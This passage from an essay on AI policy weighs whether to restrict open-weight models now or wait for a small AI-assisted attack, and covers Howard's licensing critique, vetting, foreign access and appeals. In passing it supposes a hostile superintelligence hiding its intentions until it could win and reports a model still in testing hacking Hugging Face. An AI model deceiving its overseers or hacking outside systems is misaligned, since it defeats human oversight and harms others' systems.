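Alexander would accept that outcome if it comes but, for political reasons, would not fight for it now. Alexander argues that the public dislikes preparing for threats but is eager to react to them, as it was after September 11 and COVID, so people who worry about AI should use their influence to push for early action only where waiting for a "first foreshock" would be too late. A hostile superintelligence meets that condition because it would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals with open-weight models don't meet it, because they would do some billions of dollars of damage by hacking and governments would then restrict the models. In biology, AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to cause a panic.

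CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which gives this some support. But Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the number of small attacks per year that the public recognises as AI-assisted, and T the length of the interval in years. If attacks come at random,

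chance of no warning = e^(−rT)

With one such attack every five years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 82%. With three attacks a year, it is 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would make a warning much more likely. He also thinks that hacking alone will get people's attention. That is less reassuring, because lawmakers tend to restrict whatever the last attacker used, and a hacking disaster might produce rules only about hacking. New South Wales tightened its rules on straight-pull guns after Bondi, and Congress eventually passed a law on ammonium nitrate and no other precursor.

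Governments also do not always react. Britain's Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act within days of the arrests in 1883, and Australian governments agreed on new gun laws twelve days after the Port Arthur massacre. But the United States still has not written its rule on ammonium nitrate, 31 years after the Oklahoma City bombing.

Alexander doesn't address the problem that even a prompt ban would leave every model already published in circulation, like the glass in Bostrom's story. Waiting is safe only if the models available at the time of the first small attack can't help with a much larger one, and if nobody later finds a way to improve them. Toner acknowledges that her own plan could fail if a new technique suddenly made old models far better at hacking.

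People who value open models have their own reason not to wait. According to an analysis in Breaking Defense (2026), a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would increase the likelihood of "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations", including mandatory data collection and limits on distributing models. The American order of 12 June was a mild example of such regulation, and it followed a reported weakness, not an attack.

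Alexander may well be right that a campaign to ban open weights today would fail, but governments could still prepare by deciding in advance which test results would trigger which restrictions. They could then act on a failed test, before anyone dies. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) would help with this, since it examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and makes nine predictions that events can prove wrong.

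### Who holds the top tier

Restricting a dangerous technology still leaves somebody in possession of it. The best-known warning about this is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in response to proposals to license the development of the most advanced models.

Howard argues that a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, can't be made incapable of harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model and let people use only a narrow, supervised service. Those inside the company keep the full version. If AI becomes very powerful, they gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them. People who want power will then try to buy, steal or infiltrate their way in, while an "undemocratic licensing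 board" decides who else may build such models. Howard would regulate risky uses and protect sensitive places such as laboratories, instead of regulating development.

Howard's suggestion to secure DNA printers has aged well, and the 2026 screening policy covers new ones. Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be a harmful activity, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That argument has not aged well, since in 2026 a model that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face. Rules on use, backed by liability, also do little to deter attackers who expect to die or live abroad.

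Howard's argument also contains a tension. Howard believes that controlling the spread of models is impossible, but also fears that a few groups will monopolise them. Models could spread and still be monopolised if only the rich and the ruthless get copies. But if friends share copies for free, as Howard also writes, the monopoly shouldn't last.

The concern about power remains despite these objections, and the 2026 supporters of open weights repeat it in milder terms when they warn about technology "in the hands of a few providers". Even without licensing, the cost of training already keeps most organisations out. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, notes in the post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the AI systems used inside the leading laboratories are far ahead of any open-weight model. danielms proposes halting development at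 the frontier and leaving open weights alone. Because open-weight models follow the frontier, a halt would also limit what eventually spreads, but it would do nothing about dangerous abilities that the best hosted models already have.

A less drastic answer is to apply the top tier's conditions to the people who run it. Explosives laws licensed manufacturers as well as buyers, and a hospital with a large radioactive source has to check its own staff. Anthropic proposes testing before release, but that comes too late to govern what a company does with a model internally. A regime that vets outside biologists but never examines the developer's own use would not answer Howard's objection.

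### Who gets in, and who can appeal

Vetting favours people with an employer, a registered organisation and the right passport. In July 2026 the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo argued on his blog, antirez, that volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all the bugs they otherwise could if they are outside a vetted cybersecurity programme. Much of the internet depends on their software, and well-funded attackers can retrain open-weight models to find its bugs. If he is right, the restriction weakens some of the defenders it is meant to favour.

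A partial remedy could follow the American law of 1917, under which licensed foremen issued explosives to unlicensed miners. A software foundation could similarly hold access to a restricted model and run it for volunteers who would never pass vetting on their own.

Whole countries face the same difficulty. In September, Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so a hospital in Kenya could not have applied, however good its security was. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing number of governments that want control over how AI is built and used within their borders. An access regime run entirely from Washington or San Francisco makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive to these governments and gives them no reason to help enforce its rules.

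Applicants also need a way to appeal refusals. In 1884, Germany gave people who were refused an explosives permit fourteen days to appeal. Vagle would build free-speech protections into any government licence for model weights, but the First Amendment restrains only governments, so it doesn't help a researcher refused by a company. Companies could publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions, answer by a deadline and let an outside body review refusals. An impostor might learn from full reasons what to change, but the outside body can see confidential details that are withheld from the applicant.

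Appeals are also much safer for hosted access than for publication, because a provider can cut off someone whom a reviewer wrongly admitted, but no one can recall a published model. A fair regime could therefore be generous with requests to use a dangerous model and strict with requests to release one.

None of this gives the public a say in where the tiers lie. That would require a legislature to define the harms that justify restriction, an independent evaluator to test models against that definition, and both to publish enough for voters to judge them. The definition should also expire unless lawmakers renew it, because as defences improve and open-weight models catch up, a restriction can stop protecting the public but still benefit the company that holds the top tier.
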